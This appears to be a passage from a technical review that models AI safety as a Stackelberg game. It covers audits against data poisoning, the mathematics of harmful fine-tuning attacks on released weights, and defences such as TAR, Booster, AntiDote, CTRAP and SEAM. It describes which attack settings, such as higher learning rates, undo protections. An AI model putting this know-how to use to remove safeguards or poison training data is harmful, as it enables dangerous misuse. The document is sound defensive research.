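A slower player can also exploit a system that reacts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage, and logged back on once fares had risen. Similarly, an attacker who expects patches has reason to save the best prompt until one success is enough, so the provider's record of past attacks may understate what attackers can do.

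In games that are not zero-sum, both sides may prefer the same order of play. Zrnic and colleagues show this for linear regression when people can shift their features by a limited distance to raise their predicted score. With a limit of 2, true coefficients of length 1 and no noise, their formulas give the model's owner an expected loss of 0.40 when it leads and 0.25 when it follows. The people gain 0.40 when the owner leads and 0.50 when they lead. As leaders, they shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would cause the retrained model to give those features less weight. The result describes people who want a better score and may not apply to people who want to cause harm.

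The theory also takes the other side's pace as given and assumes that the owner can measure it. If both sides choose their speed and both want to lead, each may keep slowing down, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this could keep them from interacting at all. A language model provider faces many attackers with different habits, so it probably leads against some and follows others. It is also unclear who leads when a developer trains attacker and defender models together, or retrains a reward model while the policy is still learning from it.

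### Audits as a Stackelberg security game

Even a provider that often changes its models can commit to a rule for checking them. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing such rules by solving a Stackelberg security game. In these games, a defender has too few inspectors to cover every target and commits to a probability of covering each. The attacker sees the probabilities, but not the day's assignments, and attacks one target. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this method to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used it to assign marshals to flights.

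Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for AI. A developer could decide which human feedback to recheck before training on it, how to divide reviewers among areas such as coding and medicine before release, and which of several models to assign to each kind of task after release. They offer this as a research agenda and report no experiments.

Suppose one reviewer can check only one of two areas, medicine or coding, at a time. An attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack in medicine, 1 from an undetected attack in coding, and nothing if the reviewer is checking the area attacked. The developer loses 10 from an undetected attack in medicine and 1 from one in coding. If the reviewer checks medicine with probability 0.75 and coding with probability 0.25, the attacker expects to gain 0.75 from attacking either area. If the reviewer checks medicine slightly more often, the attacker prefers coding,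 and the developer's expected loss is about 0.75. If the reviewer always checked medicine, the attacker would still choose coding, but the developer would lose 1.

The model fits only if the attacker knows the audit probabilities and its own payoffs, and the developer knows the attacker's payoffs. The attacker does not need to know the developer's payoffs, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. If the attacker cannot observe the probabilities, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the attacker must predict the audit from the developer's payoffs.

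Kim and colleagues accept that full observation is unrealistic, but defend the assumption as cautious because an audit that works when part of the policy leaks is likely to work in milder conditions. The assumption is cautious in zero-sum games, but not always in other games. In the example, an attacker who has not seen the probabilities may attack medicine anyway, in which case the developer's expected loss is 2.5. In the Nash equilibrium of the same game, the attacker chooses medicine one time in eleven and the developer's expected loss is 0.91, compared with 0.75 if the attacker sees the probabilities.

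The developer's best audit may still be the same in both cases. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy in security games where an inspector who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Air marshal schedules do not always meet this condition, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In simulated games that violated the condition, exceptions to the result were extremely rare. They became common when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as someone attacking a chatbot easily can by using a script to probe it on medicine and coding in the same afternoon.

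In feedback auditing, as Kim and colleagues note, a dishonest annotator submits corrupted examples before the developer audits them. The developer is still the leader if it commits to an audit policy beforehand and the annotator knows enough about the policy to respond to it. Kim and colleagues report that about 250 corrupted examples can be enough to compromise a model in pre-training, even in a very large dataset. A reliable random check of 1% of the data would find at least one of the 250 examples 92% of the time, but would remove only two or three on average. The audit therefore works mainly if one discovery leads the developer to discard everything from the same contributor, or if the risk of being caught deters the contributor.

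To compute such a policy, the developer also needs to estimate how much each corrupted example would change the model's behaviour, which Kim and colleagues regard as a central difficulty. If the developer is unsure which of several types of attacker it faces, finding the best random commitment is NP-hard, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

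## The best response of an attacker who starts from the released weights

An attacker who downloads a model can change every weight in it. In the earlier examples, the attacker chose between two or three harmful datasets, but a real attacker can aim for a vast range of weights. If nothing limits the attacker, the textbook Stackelberg model oddly implies that it makes no difference which weights the developer releases.

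### When the attacker can reach any weights

Let *x* be the released weights and *y* the weights after the attack. The attacker wants to lower a loss *f*(*y*), such as the negative log probability of the harmful answers in its training data. The developer wants the post-attack harm *h*(*y*) to be low. In the bilevel form, the developer chooses *x* to minimize *h*(*y*), where *y* minimizes *f* over all possible weights.

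But *x* appears in neither function, so the attacker's set of best responses and the worst harm within it are the same for every release. A company that publishes a hardened model does no better than one that publishes random numbers in the same format, because an attacker without limits could replace the downloaded weights with any others.

The derivation assumes that the attacker's loss depends only on the final weights, that the attacker can reach any weights, and that it finds the lowest loss overall. The first assumption can fail when a company fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer, because the company runs the training and can add a penalty for moving away from its own weights. Someone who publishes the weights cannot add this penalty to an attacker's training.

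The attacker often has many best responses, because a large model usually has more weights than the attacker's examples can determine, so many settings reach the lowest loss. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) points out that on a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges to the minimizer nearest its starting point. Suppose a model has two weights and the attacker's loss is (*y*₁ − 3)², which does not depend on the second weight. Gradient descent from released weights (0, 5) then ends at (3, 5), and from (0, −2) it ends at (3, −2).

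The developer still controls any behavior that the attacker's training data doesn't determine. If a fraudster trains only on phishing emails, the released weights may still determine how the model answers questions about biological weapons. This protection disappears once an attacker adds examples about weapons.

### A response with a limited budget

The released weights matter mainly because the attacker starts from them and cannot train forever. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore describe an attack as a procedure that turns released weights into altered ones within a computing limit, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. For gradient descent with learning rate η and *k* steps, the procedure is:

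*y*₀ = *x*, and *y*ᵢ₊₁ = *y*ᵢ − η∇*f*(*y*ᵢ) for *i* = 0, …, *k* − 1

The developer now minimizes *h*(*y*ₖ), which depends on *x* through the starting point. With the data, learning rate and number of steps fixed, the attacker's response is the output of the algorithm rather than an exact minimizer.

The attacker still chooses the data, the optimizer and its settings, so its response set is best understood as a set of training procedures. Its best response is the procedure with the highest payoff when applied to the released weights *x*. Equivalently, the attacker chooses among the weights it can reach from *x* within its budget. Pujara and Sinha's general bilevel problem can express this because it allows the follower's constraints to depend on the leader's choice, but the modeler has to include the budget as a constraint.

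*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines two levels of resistance by the number of training steps. The developer sets a limit on acceptable harm. A model has strong resistance if harm stays within that limit no matter how long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if it does so up to a certain number of steps. If the weights with the lowest loss are harmful, strong resistance is possible only if the attacker's algorithm never reaches them. Weak resistance is a more realistic aim, and it is enough if the attacker lacks the budget for the number of steps needed to exceed the limit.

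The number of retraining steps a protected model can resist depends on the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained several protected versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on hazardous biology and tested them with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The version protected with the method of Tamirisa and colleagues scored only 31% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. At ten times that rate, it reached 64% after about 66 steps. A developer who tried only the lower rate could truthfully report that the model resisted 500 steps of that attack, but the claim would not hold at the higher rate, which is just as easy for an attacker to use.

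### Two formulas for the hypergradient

To improve a defence by gradient descent, the developer needs the hypergradient. As in the two-firm market, it combines the direct effect of the leader's choice with its indirect effect through the follower's response. The direct effect is zero here because harm depends only on the weights after the attack. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud call such games "pure-response" in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019).

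The indirect part depends on the Jacobian d*y*/d*x*, a table of how much each attacked weight changes when each released weight changes. If the attack has converged to a minimum, the implicit function theorem gives this table without reference to the path that training took. The gradient of *f* is zero at a minimum. When *x* changes slightly, *y* has to move so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives:

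d*y*/d*x* = −(∂²*f*/∂*y*²)⁻¹ (∂²*f*/∂*y*∂*x*)

The Hessian ∂²*f*/∂*y*² contains the second derivatives of the loss and measures its curvature. The other matrix measures how the attacker's gradient changes with *x* when *y* is held fixed. For an unlimited attacker, *x* does not appear in *f*, so this other matrix is zero, which makes the hypergradient zero.

The formula also requires an invertible Hessian, so it does not apply to the ties described above. In the example with two weights, the second attacked weight changes by the same amount as the second released weight, but the formula cannot be used to calculate this change because the loss has no curvature in that direction.

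One way to represent a budget is to penalize distance from the release. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, do this in meta-learning, where a developer looks for starting weights from which a model can quickly learn new tasks. They add (λ/2)‖*y* − *x*‖² to the inner loss. If *H* is the Hessian of *f* and *I* is the identity matrix, the Hessian of the new loss is *H* + λ*I*, and the matrix of mixed derivatives is −λ*I*. The theorem then gives:

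d*y*/d*x* = λ(*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹ = (*I* + *H*/λ)⁻¹

For a single weight with curvature *c*, this equals λ/(λ + *c*). It is close to 1 when the penalty is heavy and the attacker barely changes the weight, and approaches 0 as the penalty disappears. The penalty only roughly approximates a real budget, which limits compute rather than how far the weights move.

For an attack of exactly *k* steps, the developer can differentiate each step in turn. One step replaces *y* with *y* − η∇*f*(*y*), so it multiplies any small change in *y* by *I* − η*H*. Applying the chain rule to all the steps, as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, do for meta-learning, gives:

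∇ₓ*h*(*y*ₖ) = (*I* − η*H*₀)(*I* − η*H*₁) ⋯ (*I* − η*H*ₖ₋₁) ∇*h*(*y*ₖ)

Here *H*ᵢ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at *y*ᵢ. The formula is exact for any number of gradient descent steps, whether or not the attack has converged. But the standard way of computing it stores the weights from every step. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 16 gigabytes, so storing 64 copies takes about a terabyte.

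### What remains of the release after 64 steps

The product is easy to work out for a quadratic loss with a single weight, *f*(*y*) = (*c*/2)(*y* − *m*)², where *m* is the minimum and *c* is the curvature. Each step multiplies the distance from *m* by 1 − η*c*. In the toy case from the background section, with a learning rate of 0.1, this factor was 0.8. After *k* steps:

*y*ₖ = *m* + (1 − η*c*)ᵏ(*x* − *m*)

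A small change in the released weights therefore changes the result by (1 − η*c*)ᵏ times that amount. The table shows this factor for a steep direction, where η*c* = 0.1, and a nearly flat one, where η*c* = 0.001.

| Attack steps | Steep direction | Nearly flat direction | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.034 | 0.968 | 1 |
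| 64 | 0.0012 | 0.938 | 1 |

In the steep direction, 64 steps remove almost all of the effect of the developer's choice. To keep the attacker one unit away from the minimum after those steps, the developer would have to release weights about 850 units away, and making that distance ten times greater would delay the attacker by only 22 more steps. Rosati and colleagues also see little hope of protecting real models through distance, because pre-trained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks and methods that tried to increase the distance have not worked.

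In the nearly flat direction, 94% of the influence remains, but the attacker can reduce this to 38% by using a learning rate 15 times higher. The attack still converges in the steep direction at that rate.

The last column shows a common shortcut, which replaces the product of matrices with the identity. The developer runs the attack, computes the gradient of the harm at the attacked weights, and applies that gradient to the released weights as if the attack had shifted them by a fixed amount. This requires no second derivatives and no record of the attack's path. Tamirisa and colleagues use the shortcut to train large models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also uses it, and bounds how far the resulting gradient can be from the one computed by differentiating through the attack.

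For a single weight in the steep direction, the shortcut's estimate of the effect of changing the release is about 850 times too large after 64 steps. The sign is still correct, so a developer could compensate with a smaller learning rate. With several weights, the shortcut also gets the direction wrong.

Suppose the gradient of the harm at the attacked weights is 10 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. The true hypergradient is then about 0.012 in the steep direction and 0.94 in the flat one, so the developer should change the weights almost entirely in the flat direction. The shortcut points 84 degrees from the true hypergradient, almost entirely in the steep direction, where the attacker will undo nearly all of the change. A small step along the shortcut reduces harm about a ninth as much as an equally long step along the true hypergradient.

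The shortcut became popular because it works well in meta-learning. Nichol and colleagues report that it did nearly as well as the full calculation on a standard image-recognition test. They explain this by expanding both gradients for small steps. Each gradient contains a term that lowers the average loss and a term that helps the model generalize from one batch of examples to another, and the shortcut gives the second term half the weight it has in the full gradient. They note that this expansion holds only when the learning rate times the number of steps is small. In the steep direction of the example, η*ck* is 6.4, far outside that range.

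The purpose also differs, since a developer using meta-learning wants the later training to succeed and a developer defending a model wants it to fail. In meta-learning, the inner training pushes in the direction the developer wants, whereas the attacker's steps cancel the defender's changes. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), the shortcut's bias is also irreducible, so averaging over more examples will not remove it.

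A biased gradient may still lead to a good defence, and a limit on post-attack harm does not depend on how the developer found the weights. The bias matters more when a developer treats a falling training loss as evidence that the model has become harder to attack.

### Why non-convex losses leave room for defence

A quadratic loss has a single valley, but a neural network's loss is not convex and may have many. Suppose the attacker's loss over one weight has a deep valley at 1, where the model is harmful, and a shallower one at −1, where it is harmless, with a ridge between them at 0. Gradient descent with small steps ends up in whichever valley it starts in, so this attack fails if the developer releases the model at −0.1 but succeeds if the developer releases it at 0.1.

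The hypergradient hardly reflects this difference. Once the attack has settled into either valley, a small change in the release barely changes where the attack ends, although a change from 0.1 to −0.1 would make the model safe. When the hypergradient is near zero, the release can still affect the outcome, but the developer cannot find the better release by following the gradient.

Near the ridge, the curvature is negative, so the developer's influence grows with each step. If η*c* is −0.1, each step multiplies a small change in the release by 1.1. Over 64 such steps, the change would grow by a factor of about 446. The shortcut, which always uses a factor of 1, would understate the developer's influence there.

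It is doubtful that developers can exploit such valleys in practice. Rosati and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that bad local minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, and that finding them is computationally intractable when they do. An attacker can also escape a bad minimum by adding random noise to the training steps. Rosati and colleagues therefore focus on increasing the curvature, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

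### What the attacker needs from the altered model

So far the attacker has simply minimized a loss on harmful examples. That is a poor description of what most attackers want, because aggressive fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to every request and then writes nonsense. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, include this in the attacker's payoff. In their capability-constrained Stackelberg game, the attacker responds to a release *x* with an attack *a*. Apart from the choice of letters, its payoff is:

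*v*(*x*, *a*) = *h*(*x*, *a*) − κ max(0, τ − *C*(*x*, *a*)) − cost(*a*)

Here *h*(*x*, *a*) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers after the attack, and *C*(*x*, *a*) is its score on a test of general capability. The attacker loses κ for each point by which this score falls below τ. If several attacks give the attacker the highest payoff, the developer plans for the one that is worst for the developer, as a pessimistic leader does.

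Muhamed and colleagues also define a simpler measure, capability-constrained attack success, which is the highest *h*(*x*, *a*) among attacks that leave the capability score at τ or above. They call a release (*q*, τ)-deterrent against a set of attacks if this value is below *q*.

In the following example with invented numbers, the capability score runs from 0 to 10 and the attacker needs a score of 6.

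| Attack | Harmful requests answered | Capability score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Long fine-tuning | 90% | 3 |
| Moderate fine-tuning | 55% | 6.5 |
| Brief fine-tuning | 40% | 7.5 |

The constrained attack success is 55%, so the release is (0.6, 6)-deterrent but not (0.5, 6)-deterrent. The unconstrained figure of 90% would come from a model useless to this attacker. But someone who only wants to produce abusive messages may be satisfied with a score of 3, and for that person 90% is the right figure. A developer who overestimates the capability attackers need will therefore underestimate the harm.

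The strict threshold and the payoff formula can also predict different attacks. Suppose the attacks cost nothing and κ is 0.1. Long fine-tuning is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to the attacker, more than the 0.55 from moderate fine-tuning, so the attacker accepts the damaged model and the harmful share is 90%. If κ is 0.2, long fine-tuning is worth only 0.3, and the attacker prefers the moderate version. The developer therefore has to know how much the attacker minds losing capability, as well as what score the attacker would like.

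### Attackers who can use another model

A release that meets the definition of deterrence may still not prevent harm, because an attacker may have other ways to get a harmful model. Let *v*₀ be the attacker's payoff from its best alternative. The attacker then gets the larger of *v*₀ and the payoff from the best attack on the release. If an unprotected release is worth 0.9 to the attacker and another open model is worth 0.7, a defence can lower the attacker's payoff by at most 0.2. Lowering the value of the best attack on the protected model from 0.6 to 0.1 makes no further difference, because the attacker will use the other model in either case.

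The alternative that takes the most compute is to train a model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original pre-training compute, because they could build their own model without safeguards. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves such attackers to compute governance (controls on access to computing power). Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who have the resources for distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the released one. These exclusions are sensible when researchers compare defences, but developers should state them as conditions of any safety claim. Henderson and colleagues want adapting a self-destructing model to a harmful task to be no easier than starting from scratch, which is the most that any defence of this kind can achieve.

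Most attackers have a cheaper alternative, which is to download a model that is already uncensored. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 repositories of such models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Versions edited to remove refusals complied with about 74–80% of unsafe prompts. An attacker who can use one of these models for the task has no reason to spend even a few dollars on breaking a better protected one.

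A defence is therefore most valuable when the new model can do harmful things that no other open model can, and it loses value as other developers catch up. Its value also depends on whether those developers protect their own models. If only one of several equally capable open models is strongly protected, attackers can use the others. If all but one are already strongly protected, protecting the last one removes the easy alternative and makes the existing defences more valuable.

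## Defences trained against a simulated fine-tuning attacker

A developer who wants to publish weights that resist retraining has to prepare them for attacks that have not happened yet. Most methods do this by building a simplified attacker into the training objective. *A Few Steps Further* surveys fifteen such defences, twelve of them from 2025 or 2026, and reduces them to four kinds of objective, which it calls loss templates.

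### Four templates, two of them bilevel

As before, *x* stands for the released weights and *f*(*x*) for the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the harmful answers in the attacker's data. The alignment loss *a*(*x*) is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. The factors β, γ and λ set how much each term counts.

| Template | What the developer minimizes | Inner problem |
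|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | The largest *a*(*x* + δ) over all changes δ in a limited set | The search for the most damaging δ |
| Removal of harmful information | *a*(*x*) − β*f*(*x*) + γ*R*(*x*), where *R* is high if the network still carries usable harmful information | None |
| Look-ahead | *a*(*x*) + λ*P*(*y*), where *y* is the result of a simulated attack on *x* and *P* penalizes a bad outcome | The attacker's training, cut short |
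| Coupling | *a*(*x*) + *C*(*x*), where *C* is low if learning harmful answers damages other abilities | None |

The perturbation template is a zero-sum Stackelberg game, and so a true bilevel problem. The follower picks the small change that hurts the developer most. It changes the network's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text) in the Vaccine method, and the weights in VAA. Because the developer plans for the worst change, the premises about the follower's payoffs and how it breaks ties are unnecessary.

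If a developer could solve this inner problem exactly for all weight changes up to a certain length, the solution would cover every attack that stays within that distance. If an attacker uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00001 and no gradient is longer than 10, each step moves the weights by at most 0.0001, so a limit of 0.1 covers the first 1,000 steps. At ten times the learning rate, it covers only the first 100. In practice, developers only approximate the worst change, usually with one or a few gradient steps.

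Defences that remove harmful knowledge do not model the attacker as a follower. One of them, RepNoise, pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise, in the hope of slowing an attacker. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested RepNoise and another removal method separately on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, retraining each protected model on 500 harmful examples. Both methods slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the attacker's loss was about as low as on an unprotected model. *CTRAP* attributes this to the model's general ability to learn, which selective removal leaves intact.

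The look-ahead template most closely models the game between a developer and someone who retrains the release. It is bilevel in the limited sense of the previous section, where the follower runs a fixed training procedure instead of finding a best response. The developer chooses the simulated attacker's data, learning rate and number of steps. The coupling template compares gradients or answers at the released weights, without simulating an attack.

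A defence described as bilevel does not always have the attacker as its follower. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the alignment loss among the weights that minimize the sharpness of the attacker's loss. Sharpness here is the most that the attacker's loss can fall when the weights move a small distance. The developer chooses the weights at both levels, so the bilevel form only ranks the developer's own aims, with low sharpness ahead of alignment. The attacker appears in the definition of sharpness as a single step of fixed length.

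Defences also aim for different outcomes. *A Few Steps Further* uses the term anchoring for methods that try to keep the attacked model harmless. Self-destruction methods let the attacker's loss fall but try to ruin the model's other abilities as it does. In Muhamed and colleagues' payoff, anchoring lowers the share of harmful requests the model answers, and self-destruction lowers the capability score that the attacker also needs.

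### TAR: 64 simulated steps for every update

The look-ahead approach began with meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the method behind Henderson and colleagues' demonstration on BERT-tiny. It adjusts the starting weights so that the attacker's loss stays high through several simulated steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues call their version for large language models TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It works as follows:

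1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning (training that removes specified knowledge). This safeguard need not resist tampering, but without it the model would not be safe even before an attack.
2. The developer draws several attacks from a prepared set and runs each one on a copy of the current weights. Each attack is 64 steps of fine-tuning, and the attacks use different mixtures of data.
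3. The developer measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copies, averages it over the attacks, and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. This is the first-order shortcut from the previous section.
4. To preserve the model's usefulness, the developer adds a retain loss. It combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of the model from step 1.
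5. The developer updates the weights with a weighted sum of both gradients and returns to step 2. For biosecurity, the tamper-resistance gradient counts four times as much as the retain gradient, and the loop runs 750 times.

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack but was soon low again. Maximizing the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability, worked better. Training with this loss eventually stopped the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

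Part of the reason is probably that the attacker's cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Suppose a developer averages this loss over four points of an attack. Values of 40, 1, 1 and 1 average 10.75, which is a better score for the developer than a steady 8, even though the attack has succeeded by the second point. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000, so one extreme value cannot make up for three low ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison and it still failed. A model can also reach a high cross-entropy by giving high probability to wrong tokens, whereas at maximum entropy it gives every token the same probability.

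TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, each of which ran for 500 steps by default.

| Subject | Hazardous questions, no defence | Hazardous questions, TAR before attack | Hazardous questions, TAR after attack | General accuracy, no defence | General accuracy, TAR |
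|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, also reduced biosecurity accuracy to 31.2% before the attacks, but accuracy rose to 64.9% after them. The attacks thus reversed nearly all of RMU's effect, while TAR kept most of its own. However, TAR substantially reduced general accuracy, by 10.6 points on average. A developer might accept this loss for a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish, but few users would choose such a model over an unprotected one of the same size.

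TAR did much less to preserve refusals. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's score on a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Averaging over attackers or preparing for the worst

TAR minimizes the average loss over the sampled attacks, but a real attacker can try several and keep the most successful. Suppose a hypothetical update reduces the harm from attack A from 40% to 5% but increases the harm from attack B from 50% to 60%. TAR's objective favors the update because the average harm falls from 45% to 32.5%. But a competent attacker would use B both before and after the update, so the harm after an attack rises from 50% to 60%.

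An average over attacks in an evaluation can likewise hide the few that succeed. If four of 26 attacks restored TAR's biosecurity accuracy to the undefended 70.5% and the other 22 left it at 28.1%, the average would be 34.6%, close to the reported 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues did find weaker resistance to some low-rank fine-tuning and to some learning rates outside the range used in training. During development, they added attacks that had broken interim versions of the defence, which amounts to searching for the attacker's best response by hand.

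Instead of averaging over the sampled attacks, a developer could update against whichever one did the most harm. This would bring the training closer to the Stackelberg problem, but the worst attack in a sample may be far from the worst one possible. Averaging also makes better use of a small sample, since every simulated attack contributes to the gradient. However, it gives rare attacks little weight. If a dangerous kind of attack makes up 1% of the draws, it gets only 1% of the weight, however often real attackers would choose it.

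The perturbation template aims at the worst case, but only within a set of small changes, and a long attack will move outside that set. TAR covers more realistic attacks but averages over them. To bound post-attack harm, a developer needs the worst case over realistic attacks, which neither approach provides.

### Booster: one step ahead

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step of harmful fine-tuning. Their attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads a dataset with some harmful examples among harmless ones. The provider runs the training, so the customer controls the data but not the learning rate. The provider prepares its model in advance by minimizing:

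*a*(*x*) + λ[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)], where *y* = *x* − α∇*f*(*x*)/‖∇*f*(*x*)‖

The bracket is the amount by which one step of length α lowers the attacker's loss. For a short step, this is about α times the length of the gradient, so Booster flattens the attacker's loss around the released weights but does not require that loss to be high. Huang and colleagues found that the loss on harmful data started lower than with ordinary refusal training but fell more slowly during the attack.

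Booster also omits the second-order term from the gradient, but this matters less here than in a long attack. The simulated attacker already moves in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, so changing direction slightly would barely affect how much the loss falls. For short steps, the omitted term is therefore small compared with the rest of the gradient.

Booster reduced the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 33.7% to 8.3% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with 1,000 uploaded examples of which 10% were harmful. When the customer uploaded 2,500 examples instead of 500, the harmful share rose from 3.8% to 50.9% with Booster and from 13.6% to 75.3% with ordinary refusal training. The service made 20 passes over the data each time, so the larger dataset also meant five times as many training steps.

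The defence depended heavily on the length of the simulated step, α. The harmful share was 4.7% when α was 0.01 and 8.3% when it was 0.1, but 72.4% when it was 0.5, far worse than the 31.8% without any simulated step. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a long step no longer resembles real fine-tuning and can destabilize the training. The simulation also needed enough harmful data. The harmful share was 54% with 20 harmful examples and 5.1% with 50.

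### AntiDote: a network that produces attacks

*AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, starts from a more ambitious objective, which is to find weights that minimize the harm after the worst possible fine-tuning strategy, subject to a limit on lost capability. The objective places no limit on the attacker's method or budget. Taken literally, it gives no reason to prefer one defence to another, because an attacker without limits can cause the same harm whichever weights are released.

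The training procedure solves a smaller problem that does have an answer. In place of the attacker, Sanyal and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is a set of weights for another network. It reads the language model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a low-rank patch, the same kind of correction that low-rank adaptation adds to a layer. The developer alternates between two phases:

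- With the language model fixed, the developer trains the hypernetwork to produce patches that make harmful answers more likely than safe ones.
- With the hypernetwork fixed, the developer trains the language model to prefer the safe answers even with the patch in place. A separate loss, computed without the patch, preserves its general abilities.

Generating a patch takes one pass through the hypernetwork, which uses much less compute than 64 steps of fine-tuning. The developer can also differentiate through the whole process, so it does not need the first-order approximation. But the response set now contains only the patches that this hypernetwork has learned to make, and the developer gets no warning if the hypernetwork misses a weakness that ordinary fine-tuning would find.

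The two players' losses are also not exact opposites. Let *d* be the log probability of the harmful answer minus that of the safe one. The hypernetwork maximizes log σ(*d*), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the language model minimizes −log σ(−*d*). At *d* = 5, the hypernetwork can barely improve its objective by raising *d* further, while the language model has a loss of about 5. The hypernetwork therefore concentrates on prompts where the language model still prefers the safe answer, even if raising *d* on the others would increase the language model's loss more.

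*A Few Steps Further* lists AntiDote under bounded perturbation in its table but describes it as a look-ahead defence in its text. Both classifications make sense, because the patch is a restricted change to the weights that also simulates a future attack.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights against 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts and direct changes to the weights. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier defences, with a loss of less than 0.5% on capability tests. A safety claim would need the result from the least favourable comparison rather than this maximum.

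### CTRAP and SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

CTRAP, the method of Yi and colleagues, simulates one harmful fine-tuning step, as Booster does. The developer then trains the model so that, after this step, it predicts one fixed token, such as "error", whatever the preceding text. The alignment loss still applies to the model before the step. Training therefore has to find weights at which the model works normally but collapses if fine-tuning moves them in the harmful direction.

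After an attack with 500 harmful examples, the defended 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for ordinary refusal training. Averaged over attacks with 100 to 500 harmful examples, the defence reduced the share of harmful answers from 39.4% to 5.2% on this model, from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama 2 and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2. It had little effect on accuracy for customers who fine-tuned on harmless data: compared with ordinary training, average accuracy across the three models was the same on mathematics problems, 0.7 points lower on classifying news and 0.7 points higher on judging film reviews.

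As with Booster, the simulated step had to be the right size. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful share was 2.2% for a step size of 0.1, but 12.2% for 0.01 and 10.5% for 1.

A model that answers a dangerous question with a string of "error" tokens counts as harmless in these tests. That is fair if the attacker needs usable answers. But the defence succeeds only if the model collapses before the attacker has collected the answers they wanted, so a developer should measure harm and capability throughout the attack and not just at the end.

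Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aim for a similar collapse without simulating any of the attacker's steps. Their method, SEAM, computes one gradient on harmful data and one on harmless data, and trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions. The coupling loss is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed. A second term raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps, and a third teaches the model to refuse.

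Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the harmless one is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is −0.6. A step of length 0.1 against the harmful gradient lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.1 and raises the loss on harmless tasks by about 0.06. To first order, the cosine therefore gives the same information as a very short look-ahead, which is why a single-level objective can represent an attack at all.

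The same example shows a limit of coupling. An attacker who trains on both kinds of data with equal weight steps against the sum of the two gradients, (0.4, 0.8). A small step lowers both losses at the same rate, so the attacker makes progress on harmful answers without damaging the model, though more slowly than before. This works to first order whenever the gradients are not exactly opposed.

Differentiating the cosine exactly would require the Hessians of both losses. Wang and colleagues instead compare each gradient with the gradient at a point a small distance ε away. They prove that the error of this estimate is at most

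(ε/2)(*L*₁/‖*g*₁‖ + *L*₂/‖*g*₂‖)

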